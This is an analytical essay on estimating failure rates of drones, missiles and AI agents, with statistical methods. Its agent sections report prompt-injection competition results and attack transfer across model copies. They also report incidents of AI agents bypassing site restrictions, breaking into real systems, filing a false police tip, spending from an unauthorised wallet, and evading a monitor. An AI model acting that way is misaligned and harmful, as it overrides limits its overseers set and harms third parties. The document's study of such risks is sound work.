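The point at which counting starts could have a similar effect. If 100 guided drones take off, 40 fail before lock-on and 48 of the other 60 hit, the success rate is 80% per lock-on but 48% per launch. Comparing that 80% with an ordinary drone's rate per launch would overstate the module's benefit, because the 80% leaves out the 40 drones that failed before the module took over.

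A fair test would fit the module to every drone and decide at random, after the crew has accepted the mission, whether the pilot may use it. Each crew would then fly both with and without the module, using the same hardware and facing a similar mix of targets and jamming. The crew would log every request and launch, and count a launch as guided if the pilot was assigned to use the module, even if the pilot never locked on. Someone who did not know the assignment would judge the result from separate footage, using a definition of success set in advance. The judge would also record strikes on the wrong target, which none of the published success rates separates from ordinary misses.

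The number of sorties needed depends on the size of the gain. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

To detect a rise from 20% to 80%, the formula gives only 7 sorties in each group, but 15 would be safer because the approximation is poor for small samples. Detecting a rise from 43% to 53% would take about 390 in each group, or 780 in all. Even this larger test would use fewer drones than the Unmanned Systems Forces did in a day in January 2026, when they used about 1,200 FPVs daily. Ukraine may already have run such a test and kept the result secret.

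## Software agents under deliberate attack

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the technology behind chatbots, chooses its own steps towards a goal. It may browse websites, write and run code, or spend money through accounts its user has connected. The user sets the goal and sometimes approves payments or messages, but an agent can run for hours without anyone checking what it does.

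An opponent can attack an agent just by writing something for it to read. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or email, and the agent may follow them as if they had come from its user. The result could be a leaked medical record or an unauthorized payment. Estimates of how often this will happen can draw on test records for software agents, including one with well over a million attempts, instead of a loss rate borrowed from the military cases.

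### Three failure rates from one competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition that the company Gray Swan AI ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 language models in 44 invented deployments. One agent was a medical clerk with the records of 100 patients, and the attacker tried to obtain another patient's record. The tools and data were simulated, so nobody was harmed.

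The organizers defined success for each deployment in advance. AI judges scored the attempts first, and entrants could appeal to human experts. Entrants had reason to appeal when a judge wrongly rejected an attempt but not when it wrongly accepted one, so judging errors probably raised the number of recorded successes a little.

The entrants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time. The paper's main measure divides successes by user sessions, which gives 12.7%. If both figures cover the same successes, there were about 490,000 sessions, with an average of nearly four attempts in each. The entrants repeatedly broke all 22 models, so the failure rate by model was 100%.

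The rate per session also depends on whether the attack is direct, meaning the agent's own user is hostile, or indirect, meaning the hostile instructions are in outside data. Indirect attacks are the danger for an agent with an honest user.

| Type of failure | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopting a forbidden objective | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
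| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones. The overall 12.7% would have been higher if more entrants had chosen them.

With 1.8 million attempts, the usual 95% interval around 3.4% is only about 0.03 percentage points either side, but it is a poor guide to how often real attackers would succeed. The entrants learned at once whether an attempt had worked, which a criminal may not. They could also win prizes for the number of successes, which rewarded repeating an attack that worked. On the other hand, many of the failed attempts were probably experiments that a criminal would never use against a real target.

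### What newer models score

Developers publish more recent figures in system cards, the safety and performance reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 separates results by type of work and number of attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarizes the results for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from the 2025 competition. Digital Applied (2026) reports figures for two more models from the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.

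| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding work | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Gray Swan benchmark | about 18% at one attempt |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% at one attempt, "near-zero" at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
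| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |

The first two rows describe the same model, so a buyer who knew only that Opus 4.6 was "tested against prompt injection" would know very little. Even the 0% result, from 200 attempts, is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5% per attempt by the rule of three. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

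Still, newer models are harder to attack. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external Gray Swan benchmark. Newer models are still vulnerable to indirect attacks, though. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely succeeded through chat but succeeded more often through tools and outside content.

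The drop from 18% to 0.1% may overstate progress, because the Gray Swan benchmark began with attacks that people devised against older models. An agent that resists nearly every known attack could still be vulnerable to a new one, as Ukraine's defences were to the jet-powered Shahed.

### An attacker who keeps trying

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes k attempts succeeds at least once with probability

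1 − (1 − p)^k.

This is the survival formula for repeated drone missions, seen from the opponent's side.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.41% | 4% | 34% | 98% |
| 3.4% | 29% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 17.8% | 86% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A pilot who repeatedly attacks an air-defence battery will probably be shot down. An attacker who emails a software agent risks much less, and each email costs almost nothing, so the attacker can realistically try a thousand times unless someone notices and blocks the emails.

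The formula also shows why a published rate needs a clear unit. The 0.41% for Fable 5 comes from a test with 200 attempts per scenario. If it is the success rate per attempt, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios that attackers broke within 200 attempts, the success rate over 200 attempts is 0.41%.

Neither reading gives the failure rate of a deployed agent, because most of what an agent reads is harmless. If a share a of the pages contains an attack, the chance of at least one failure in n pages is

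1 − (1 − a × p)^n.

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 pages a month, one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and each attack has a 1% chance of success. The agent has about a 0.1% chance of failing in any month. If someone singles it out and sends it 100 hostile emails, the chance rises to 63%, even though each attack is no more likely to succeed than before. Laboratory tests can measure how often attacks succeed, but not how many attacks an agent will face, which depends on how many attackers there are and whom they target.

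### When attempts are not independent

The results for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface provide a check on the formula. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative success rate would reach 78.6% by the eighth attempt, but in the test it took 200.

The likely reason is that some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose 21.4% of tasks are immune and each attempt on the rest succeeds 22.6% of the time. First attempts would still succeed 17.8% of the time on average, but the chance of at least one success would nearly reach its ceiling of 78.6% after about 20 attempts. The true curve may rise more gradually, since two points aren't enough to determine its shape. Either way, applying the formula to an average rate overstates how often repeated attempts succeed when the targets differ.

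Working backwards from the 78.6% to a rate per attempt is just as risky. Assuming independence gives 0.8%, but the actual rate is 23 times that.

In a run of the same test with safeguards switched on, the rate at 200 attempts fell to 57.1%, so the safeguards prevented about a quarter of the breaches.

Attackers can improve their chances by learning from failed attempts. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the chance by one percentage point on the next attempt. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 43%, compared with 10% if the attacker learned nothing. OpenAI's o3 model was added to the competition late, after entrants had practised on the other models for weeks, and Zou and colleagues note that this may have inflated its failure rate.

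### One working attack, every copy

Two drones of the same type differ slightly in their parts and wear, whereas a developer may run thousands of identical copies of one model. An attacker can often rent a copy and practise on it without alerting the victim.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent and each new attack has a 1% chance of working. An attacker who makes one independent attempt on each copy should expect to breach 10. An attacker who first tries 100 ideas on a private copy has a 63% chance of finding one that works. If that attack works on every copy, the attacker breaches 634 on average, counting the times the search finds nothing. If it works on only half of them, because they have different instructions and tools, the average is 317.

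Shared faults also make a clean record much less reassuring. Suppose 100 different attacks have each reached all 1,000 copies, and none has succeeded. If these were 100,000 independent attempts, the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.003%. But if an attack that works on one copy works on all of them, there have been only 100 trials, and the bound is 3%. The Shahed salvos had a milder form of this problem.

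The competition results suggest that attacks often transfer between models as well as between copies of the same model. The organizers collected 4,700 of the better attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. A single attempt succeeded on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts succeeded on nearly all of them for most models. The single-attempt rate is far above the 3.4% in the competition, mainly because the organizers had left out the attacks that didn't work.

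Models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses. One attack, with only the goal changed, worked on 45% to 58% of behaviours across three Google models and on 33% for models from two other companies. Using agents from different developers therefore gives some protection, but less than it would if the agents failed independently. Zou and colleagues warn of correlated failures for this reason.

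### Incidents without an attacker

Developers have also begun to disclose failures outside such tests. In most of these cases nobody was trying to make the agent fail, so they are more like the Reaper's accidents than its losses over Iran.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. One model ran commands on a university's server after an analysis tool returned an error, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Another submitted a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Anderson's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* reports that Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task.

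Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 such cases by 16 October. In one, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports that the six cases disclosed in September all came to light during training or evaluation.

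As a loss record, these disclosures have several gaps:

- **Selection.** OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms and to findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). A tenth failure of a familiar kind may never appear. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company left out its agents' takeover of a German wiki forum because it resembled cases it had already shared.
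- **Unit.** One of OpenAI's cases covers 27 altered summaries. The wiki takeover reportedly involved over 15,000 edits. The US State Department counted 20 visa applications from an Anthropic model, 19 of them in one month, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). These could be 20 failures or two.
- **Delay.** Most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from May or June. Agents may have behaved better afterwards, but the company often took months to find or disclose a case, so later ones may still be missing.
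- **Search effort.** Anthropic looked first for severe incidents and then for minor ones. The count would have risen even if the models had not changed.

Victims can't be relied on to fill these gaps. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, because a spam filter had caught it.

Incident counts would be an even worse basis for comparing developers. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the independent evaluation organization METR, includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may only show that Anthropic had published more detail.

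### One record with a denominator

Anthropic did publish an exposure figure for an earlier group of incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations. Claude had been told to attack a fictional target and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

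Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,500, with an exact 95% interval from about one in 64,000 to one in 11,000. Four of the six were repeats of one exercise against the same company. Counting those four as one incident leaves three incidents, or one per 47,000 runs.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed, which brought the total to seven runs. It also widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The rate now varies several thousandfold depending on the denominator used.

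| Exposure | Runs with a break-in | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs in the first search | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts flagged for signs of internet access | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The last rate is nearly meaningless as a measure of risk because most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking exercises. Even the first rate may be too low, since it includes runs that never met the conditions that led to a break-in. When Anthropic recreated those conditions in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. As with the Patriot's friendly shootdowns, a failure that is rare across all uses can be common when the conditions for it are present.

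The recorded cause also changed, so a table of causes compiled in July would have been wrong by the autumn. In July Anthropic considered the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After further tests, it concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real, and it called their behaviour reckless.

### The rate nobody can calculate

The published data show how often attacks succeed per attempt under test conditions and, in one set of exercises, how often break-ins occur per run, but not how often attacks succeed per task in ordinary use. Calculating that would require the number of tasks in which agents read outside material, the share of those tasks that contained an attack, and the number of attacks that worked, including those nobody noticed. The 19 OpenAI cases could come from a million tasks or a billion, and OpenAI, quoted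 in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, cautions that they do not reflect how often misalignment occurs.

Automated monitoring comes closest to giving a rate for everyday failures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic's monitors found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses). A long task can involve a thousand responses. If each had an independent 0.01% chance of including a circumvention, almost 10% of such tasks would include at least one. Monitors also miss some failures. Anthropic found that one of its newer kinds of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated.

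Better incident reports would help establish causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs and details of an agent's tools for investigators. Developers would also have to publish how many tasks ended without an incident for anyone to calculate a failure rate.

Outside searches could help estimate how many incidents developers miss. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers traced OpenAI's agents to websites that the company had not disclosed. If two searches are independent, the total number of incidents is roughly the product of the numbers each search found, divided by the number both found. Suppose a developer finds 20 incidents, outsiders find 12, and six are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 12 / 6 = 40. The two lists together contain 26 incidents, so an estimated 14 remain unknown to both groups. The estimate will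 be too low if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous cases, such as agents that leave thousands of edits on a public wiki.

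## Combining unlike records into an estimate for a new system

A system that has never operated against an opponent has no combat loss record, so the first estimate of its failure rate has to come from the records of other systems.

| Case | Period | Exposure | What counts as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-1 | 1944–45 | Launch | Did not reach London | 77% |
| Lightning Bug | 1964–75 | Flight | Not recovered | 16% |
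| Patriot | 1991 | Engagement | Scud not stopped, by rival definitions | 41–91% |
| Patriot | 2003 | Engagement | Target was a friendly aircraft | 18% |
| Reaper, accidents | To 2021 | 100,000 flight hours | Aircraft destroyed | 1.6 |
| Reaper over Iran | 2026 | 100,000 flight hours (assumed) | Lost from any cause | About 77 |
| Shahed and decoys | 2025 | Launch | No recorded hit | 87% |
| FP-1 | 2024–26 | Launch | No success, by the maker's account | 30%, later 90% |
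| FPV drones, one team | 2024–25 | Sortie | No hit with an explosion | 57% |
| Software agents | 2025 | Attacker's attempt | Attack worked | 3.4% |

The percentages range from about 3% to 91%, but much of that range comes from what people chose to count. The Lightning Bug record, for example, gives a loss rate of 16% per flight but 55% per machine, because 562 of the 1,016 drones never came back. A typical drone flew three missions, according to Hush-Kit's *Drone War Vietnam* (2021).

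Several rows can't be put on the same scale. The Reaper's figures are events per hour, and converting them to a share of flights requires guessing how long each flight lasted. The Patriot's 18% depends on how many missiles the enemy fired. For software agents, the attacker decides how many attempts there are, so an agent may complete a thousand tasks without being attacked, or be attacked a thousand times during one task. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* mainly counts by session, which gives a much higher rate than counting by attempt.

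The figures for one-way weapons (the V-1, Shahed, FP-1 and FPV) are more comparable, since each row gives the share of launches that achieved nothing. But their targets still differ in difficulty, because a city is much easier to hit than a moving truck.

### One drone, five base rates

Suppose an air force is about to fly a new reconnaissance drone at low altitude, on a programmed route, over a country with modern air defences. The drone fits several groups of past cases.

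| Reference class | Loss rate per flight |
|---|---|
| All Lightning Bugs | 16% |
| The first two low-altitude Lightning Bugs, 1966–68 | 35–37% |
| The last low-altitude Lightning Bug, 1974–75 | 3% |
| Reapers over Iran, if flights averaged 20 hours | 1.5–15% |
| Attack drones and decoys over Ukraine, share stopped in October 2026 | 82% |

Each class matches the new drone only in part. The Lightning Bugs had the same task but faced the defences of fifty years ago. The attack drones faced modern defences, but they flew at cities where interceptor crews were waiting for them.

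Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. They usually treat it as an objection to defining probability as a frequency, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the rival definitions, including probability as degree of belief, have versions of it. A planner therefore can't avoid the problem by asking experts how confident they feel instead of using the records, because the experts also have to decide which past cases the new drone resembles.

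The case for still starting from a reference class is that people who reason only from the details of their own project tend to make worse estimates. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a paper on the risks of superhuman AI, cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. They called starting from a reference class the "outside view" and thought it much more likely to give a realistic estimate than the "inside view", which relies on the project's own details, if people apply both with equal skill. The paper also cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's finding that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

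One objection is that the choice of reference class can decide the answer. The forum post *By what metric do you judge a reference class* argues that one can almost always pick a class that gives the result one wants. The drone's supporters could cite 3% and its critics 82%, both from real records. Freitas-Groff calls this exchange "reference-class tennis" and considers it less damaging than it sounds, because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread between them is informative. His own classes put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That range at least shows which comparisons a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low figure.

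False precision is the more serious danger. The confidence interval around a base rate covers only random variation within the reference class, so a large but unsuitable class gives a narrow interval around the wrong number. The Shahed's hit rate for early 2025 had an interval less than one percentage point wide, but by May the true rate was about six times higher.

With enough cases, an analyst can test which grouping predicts best. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 language models. To succeed, an attack usually also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

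Grouping those models by ability would have worked badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time on Kimi K2. Grouping by developer would have worked better for Anthropic, whose three models had rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3%, but it would have failed for Google. When the organizers replayed a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

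### A rate for each case, and a spread between them

A hierarchical model, also called a random-effects model, combines several records by assuming that each case has its own true rate and that these rates come from a common distribution. The new system's rate is then one more draw from that distribution.

Cases can be combined only if they share the same unit of exposure and the same definition of failure. The eight photographic models of the Lightning Bug meet that condition, with loss rates per flight of 38.5%, 45.8%, 35.1%, 36.2%, 36.7%, 23.9%, 12.8% and 2.7%.

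1. Give each model its own loss rate p, so that its losses in n flights follow the binomial model.
2. Assume that the eight values of p come from a beta distribution, which describes a spread of rates between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, a and b, give an average of a/(a + b).
3. Estimate how much the true rates differ. The observed rates average 29%, with a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points. Chance within each model's record accounts for about 4.2 points, which leaves √(14.6² − 4.2²) = 14.0 points of real difference.
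4. Choose a and b to match the average, m, and the spread, s:

a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1 = (0.29 × 0.71)/0.14² − 1 = 9.5.

Splitting 9.5 in the proportion 29 to 71 gives a = 2.8 and b = 6.7, or roughly 3 and 7. This starting distribution, called a prior, has the same weight as ten earlier flights with three losses. The eight models made 2,476 flights in total, but they differ so much that their records provide little information about a ninth model.

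For a new model, the chance of k losses in n flights follows the beta-binomial distribution:

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, a standard function that a spreadsheet can calculate. The chance that a new model survives its first 20 flights without a loss is 2.3%. With a fixed loss rate of 30%, it would be 0.08%. A clean start is nearly thirty times likelier under the hierarchical model, because the new drone might be one of the good ones.

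### The average and the next case

The same eight records give three quite different intervals.

| What the interval describes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| The loss rate, if all 2,476 flights shared one | 16–19% |
| The average loss rate across models | 17–41% |
| The loss rate of the next model | 7–60% |

The last row is a prediction interval, which is the one that matters to someone about to fly a new model of drone. More flights by the old models would narrow the first interval but would hardly change the last, because the models would still differ from one another. The contrast is more extreme in the software competition. Pooling all its attempts gives an interval of 3.12% to 3.25% for the success rate, although the rates of individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

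Medical researchers face this problem when they combine trials. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses seven trials of an antidepressant. On average, the drug lowered scores on a depression scale by 3.57 points more than a placebo, with an interval of 2.17 to 4.97. The widest prediction interval for a new trial ran from 8.1 points better than placebo to 0.94 points worse, so the drug might not work in the next group of patients even though it works on average.

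The 7–60% range for the next Lightning Bug is probably too narrow, because it treats the spread as known when it comes from only eight models. A common correction uses the formula

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where τ is the spread between the true rates, SE is the standard error of their average, and t comes from Student's t distribution, which gives wider intervals when there are fewer cases. Analysts often apply it to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that the limits can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. For the eight models it gives 2% to 85%.

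Even corrected prediction intervals can miss too often. *Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2019) reports that a widely used version falls short of its stated coverage, especially with fewer than 20 studies. According to *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026), the main reason is that a few studies give only a rough estimate of how much the true values differ. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, reduce the problem by simulating many plausible values of that spread instead of relying on one. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, report that their intervals typically reach 95% coverage with more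 than three studies.

But that coverage is an average over many imagined analyses. When Mátrai and colleagues simulated sets of five very different studies, about 60% of the intervals from Nagashima's method covered more than 99% of the true values. A few covered only 20–60%, which brought the average down to about 95%. A planner with only one interval can't tell whether its coverage is high or low.

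Researchers disagree about what to do when the prediction interval is very wide. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a medical review, did not pool studies whose prediction interval was wider than 10 percentage points. That rule would also exclude pooling the Lightning Bug records. *Response to commentary on "pembrolizumab in gestational trophoblastic neoplasia"* defends the decision to pool a few dissimilar studies and report only the interval for the average, because a prediction interval running from near 0% to 100% would confuse readers. But that interval would be useful to a commander, since it would show that the old records can't establish how often the new system will fail and that the system needs trials.

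A wide interval is easier to use when converted into the chance of crossing a limit that matters. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for medical treatments. If the air force can't sustain losing more than 40% of its drones per flight, the prior of 3 and 7 gives a 23% chance that the new drone's loss rate exceeds that limit.

### Twenty flights without a loss

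The new drone's own flights soon outweigh the prior. With a beta prior, the update is simple addition. After k losses in n flights, a becomes a + k and b becomes b + n − k, so the estimated loss rate is

(3 + k) / (10 + n).

After 20 flights without a loss, the estimate falls from 30% to 3/30 = 10%, and the 95% range shrinks from 7–60% to 2–23%. There is still a 43% chance that the true loss rate is above 10%.

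The next table repeats the update for three priors, each worth ten flights, as if planners had started from different reference classes.

| New drone's record | Prior average 5% | Prior average 30% | Prior average 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flights | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| 20 flights, no losses | 1.7% | 10% | 27% |
| 100 flights, no losses | 0.5% | 2.7% | 7.3% |
| 100 flights, 10 losses | 9.5% | 12% | 16% |

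After a hundred flights with ten losses, the three planners' estimates nearly agree. After a hundred flights without a loss, their estimates are closer in percentage points than they were at the start, but the highest is still 16 times the lowest. The choice of reference class therefore still matters for very rare failures, even after a long record without losses. Freitas-Groff found the same problem with inventions that once seemed to threaten humanity. None has caused extinction, yet his estimates of the risk from the next one range from 0.6% to 6.3%, depending on how he groups the inventions.

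### Trials without an opponent

These updates assume that the 20 flights faced the defences the drone will meet in war. Flights over a home test range are weaker evidence, so analysts often count each one as a fraction of a flight. If each test flight counts as a quarter, 20 clean flights count as five, and the estimate falls only to 3/15 = 20%.

Discounting breaks down when there are many tests. At a quarter each, 200 clean test flights would bring the estimate down to 5%, even though nobody had ever shot at the drone. It is better to separate the causes of loss. If a share f of flights fail through faults and the enemy destroys a share e of the rest, the loss rate is

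1 − (1 − f)(1 − e).

With f = 10% and e = 22%, this gives an estimated loss rate of 30%. Two hundred test flights without a failure could bring f close to zero, but they don't measure e, so the estimate can't fall below 22%. Only experience against an opponent, or a good imitation of one, can reduce e.

The opponent in a trial must also be free to adapt. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted easily got past defences that had reported a 0% attack success rate. The type of trial matters too. In the results that VentureBeat describes, Claude Opus 4.6's clean record in restricted coding work would have poorly predicted its performance on a graphical interface.

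A trial can also be harsher than real use. Competitors in Dziemian's study could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, but a criminal would usually have to guess. The paper therefore treats its rates as an upper bound, though only for attackers who get a single turn.

### Filling gaps in the record

Anything missing from the records is also missing from a prior based on them. Where two independent lists of losses overlap, the calculation used above for software incidents can estimate how many losses are on neither list. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists developed it to count animals by catching, marking and releasing some, then checking how many animals in a second catch are marked.

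Suppose a depot's log lists 30 lost drones, outside analysts find the wrecks of 24, and 18 drones are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40, so about four losses are missing from both lists. Allowing for chance, the total is probably between 36 and 45. If the drones made 400 flights, the estimated loss rate is about 10%, compared with 7.5% from the log alone.

The estimate depends heavily on matching the wrecks correctly. If the analysts can't read the serial numbers on three of the shared wrecks and treat them as different drones, the overlap drops to 15 and the estimate rises to 48.

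The formula also assumes that the lists are independent. Suppose 60 drones went down, 20 near roads and 40 in remote forest, and each list includes 90% of those near roads but only 30% of those in the forest. Both lists then have 30 drones, with about 20 in common, and the formula gives 45 instead of 60. The problem is worse when one list takes its figures from the other, as with the congressional count of Reapers, because their agreement then provides no information about losses that both missed.

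Without two independent lists, an analyst can still calculate bounds on the failure rate. If a force launched 100 drones and recorded the outcome of 60, of which 12 failed, the overall rate must be between 12% (if all the others succeeded) and 52% (if they all failed). Assuming that the unrecorded drones failed at between half and three times the recorded rate of 20% narrows the range to between 16% and 36%. The assumption may be wrong, but readers can see it and replace it with their own.

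The 1991 Patriot record allows similar bounds. If the auditors' 4 successes and Postol and Lewis's 28 failures are all correct, the failure rate over the 44 engagements was between 64% and 91%.

Claims from opposing sides are less reliable as bounds. Jajcay's log gives a 57% failure rate for FPV drones, while EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones 'Fall Prey' To Russian EW Attacks* reports a Russian counter-drone unit's claim that 90% miss. The two figures come from different units, and the Russian unit had a reason to exaggerate, so the true rate for another team could fall outside the range between them.

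### Predicting the cases already known

One way to check the method is to leave out each case in turn, predict its rate from the others and see whether the prediction interval contains the observed rate. For the eight photographic Lightning Bugs, the beta method's interval contains the observed rate for all but the last model, the SD.

That check is too generous, because it uses later models to predict earlier ones. A planner at the time would have had only the earlier models, so the last column uses only those.

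| Model | Actual loss rate | Predicted from the other seven | Predicted from earlier models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB, from 1968 | 24% | 6–63% | 34–42% |
| SC, from 1969 | 13% | 9–60% | 26–46% |
| SD, from 1974 | 3% | 15–53% | 15–53% |

All three forecasts from earlier models fail. The loss rates of the first five models differed by no more than chance would produce, so the method estimated zero spread before the SB and treated them as one rate. Mátrai and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations, where an estimated spread of zero often led to intervals that were much too narrow.

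The three misses were also all too pessimistic, because the model ignores the order of the cases and losses were falling as crews, tactics and equipment improved. The same error makes forecasts too optimistic when the opponent improves, as Russia's air defences did against the FP-1.

When the log-odds formula is applied to any three of the four one-way weapons in the first table, its interval contains the failure rate of the fourth, using the later figure of 90% for the FP-1. But the intervals are so wide that they were unlikely to miss. The narrowest, for the FPV, runs from 32% to 99%. With all four weapons included, the interval is 51% to 94% for the average failure rate and 16% to 99% for the rate of a fifth weapon.

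## How human oversight and recovery change what gets counted

A failure rate describes a machine together with the people and backups around it. These differed a great deal between the V-1 and one FPV team's drones, so their failure rates of 77% and 57% are hard to compare, even though both are shares of launches. A pilot steered each FPV towards its target, but nobody could correct a V-1 in flight.

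| Case | Who watched | Who could intervene, and how fast | Without contact | Machine recoverable? | Loss acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-1 | Almost nobody | Nobody | Flew on and dived at a preset distance | No | Yes |
| Lightning Bug | From 1966, an officer on the launch aircraft | That officer, while in radio range | Followed its programmed route | Yes | Often |
| Patriot | Crew on site | The crew, within seconds | In automatic mode, fired unless the crew stopped it | Battery yes, interceptor no | Interceptor only |
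| Reaper | Pilot and sensor operator | The pilot, after a second or more | Flies a preloaded route | Yes | On some missions |
| Shahed | Nobody, or an operator by video | Nobody, or that operator | Flies on to its target | No | Yes |
| FPV drone | Pilot by live video | The pilot, almost at once | Usually fails, unless locked on to a target | Rarely | Yes |
| Software agent | A user, a monitor or nobody | Anyone watching, from before the action to months later | Keeps working | Yes, from a copy | The program's, but not the harm |

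A basic FPV drone can do nothing without its pilot, so the pilot is part of the system rather than a safeguard. Human intervention can count as a rescue only for a machine that could have finished the task alone, such as a Lightning Bug on its programmed route or a software agent.

### From the recorded rate to the underlying one

For such machines, the recorded failure rate depends on how often something goes wrong and on the rescue share, or how often a person or backup corrects it in time:

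recorded failure rate = underlying fault or attack rate × (1 − rescue share).

If 2% of missions end in a recorded failure and operators rescue 90% of the missions that go wrong, then 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 20% of missions go wrong. The rescued missions look like ordinary successes afterwards.

| Rescue share | Underlying rate behind a recorded 2% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 20% |
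| 95% | 40% |
| 98% | 100% |

A recorded rate of 2% is therefore compatible with a machine that rarely goes wrong and with one that goes wrong every time.

The difference between the failure rates with and without human intervention matters most when an opponent can stop operators from intervening. Suppose 20% of missions would fail without intervention, but operators reduce that to 2%. If an enemy jammer cuts the control link on a quarter of missions, those missions fail 20% of the time and the rest 2%, so the overall rate rises from 2% to 6.5%, even if the jamming causes no new faults.

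### Why rescues go unrecorded

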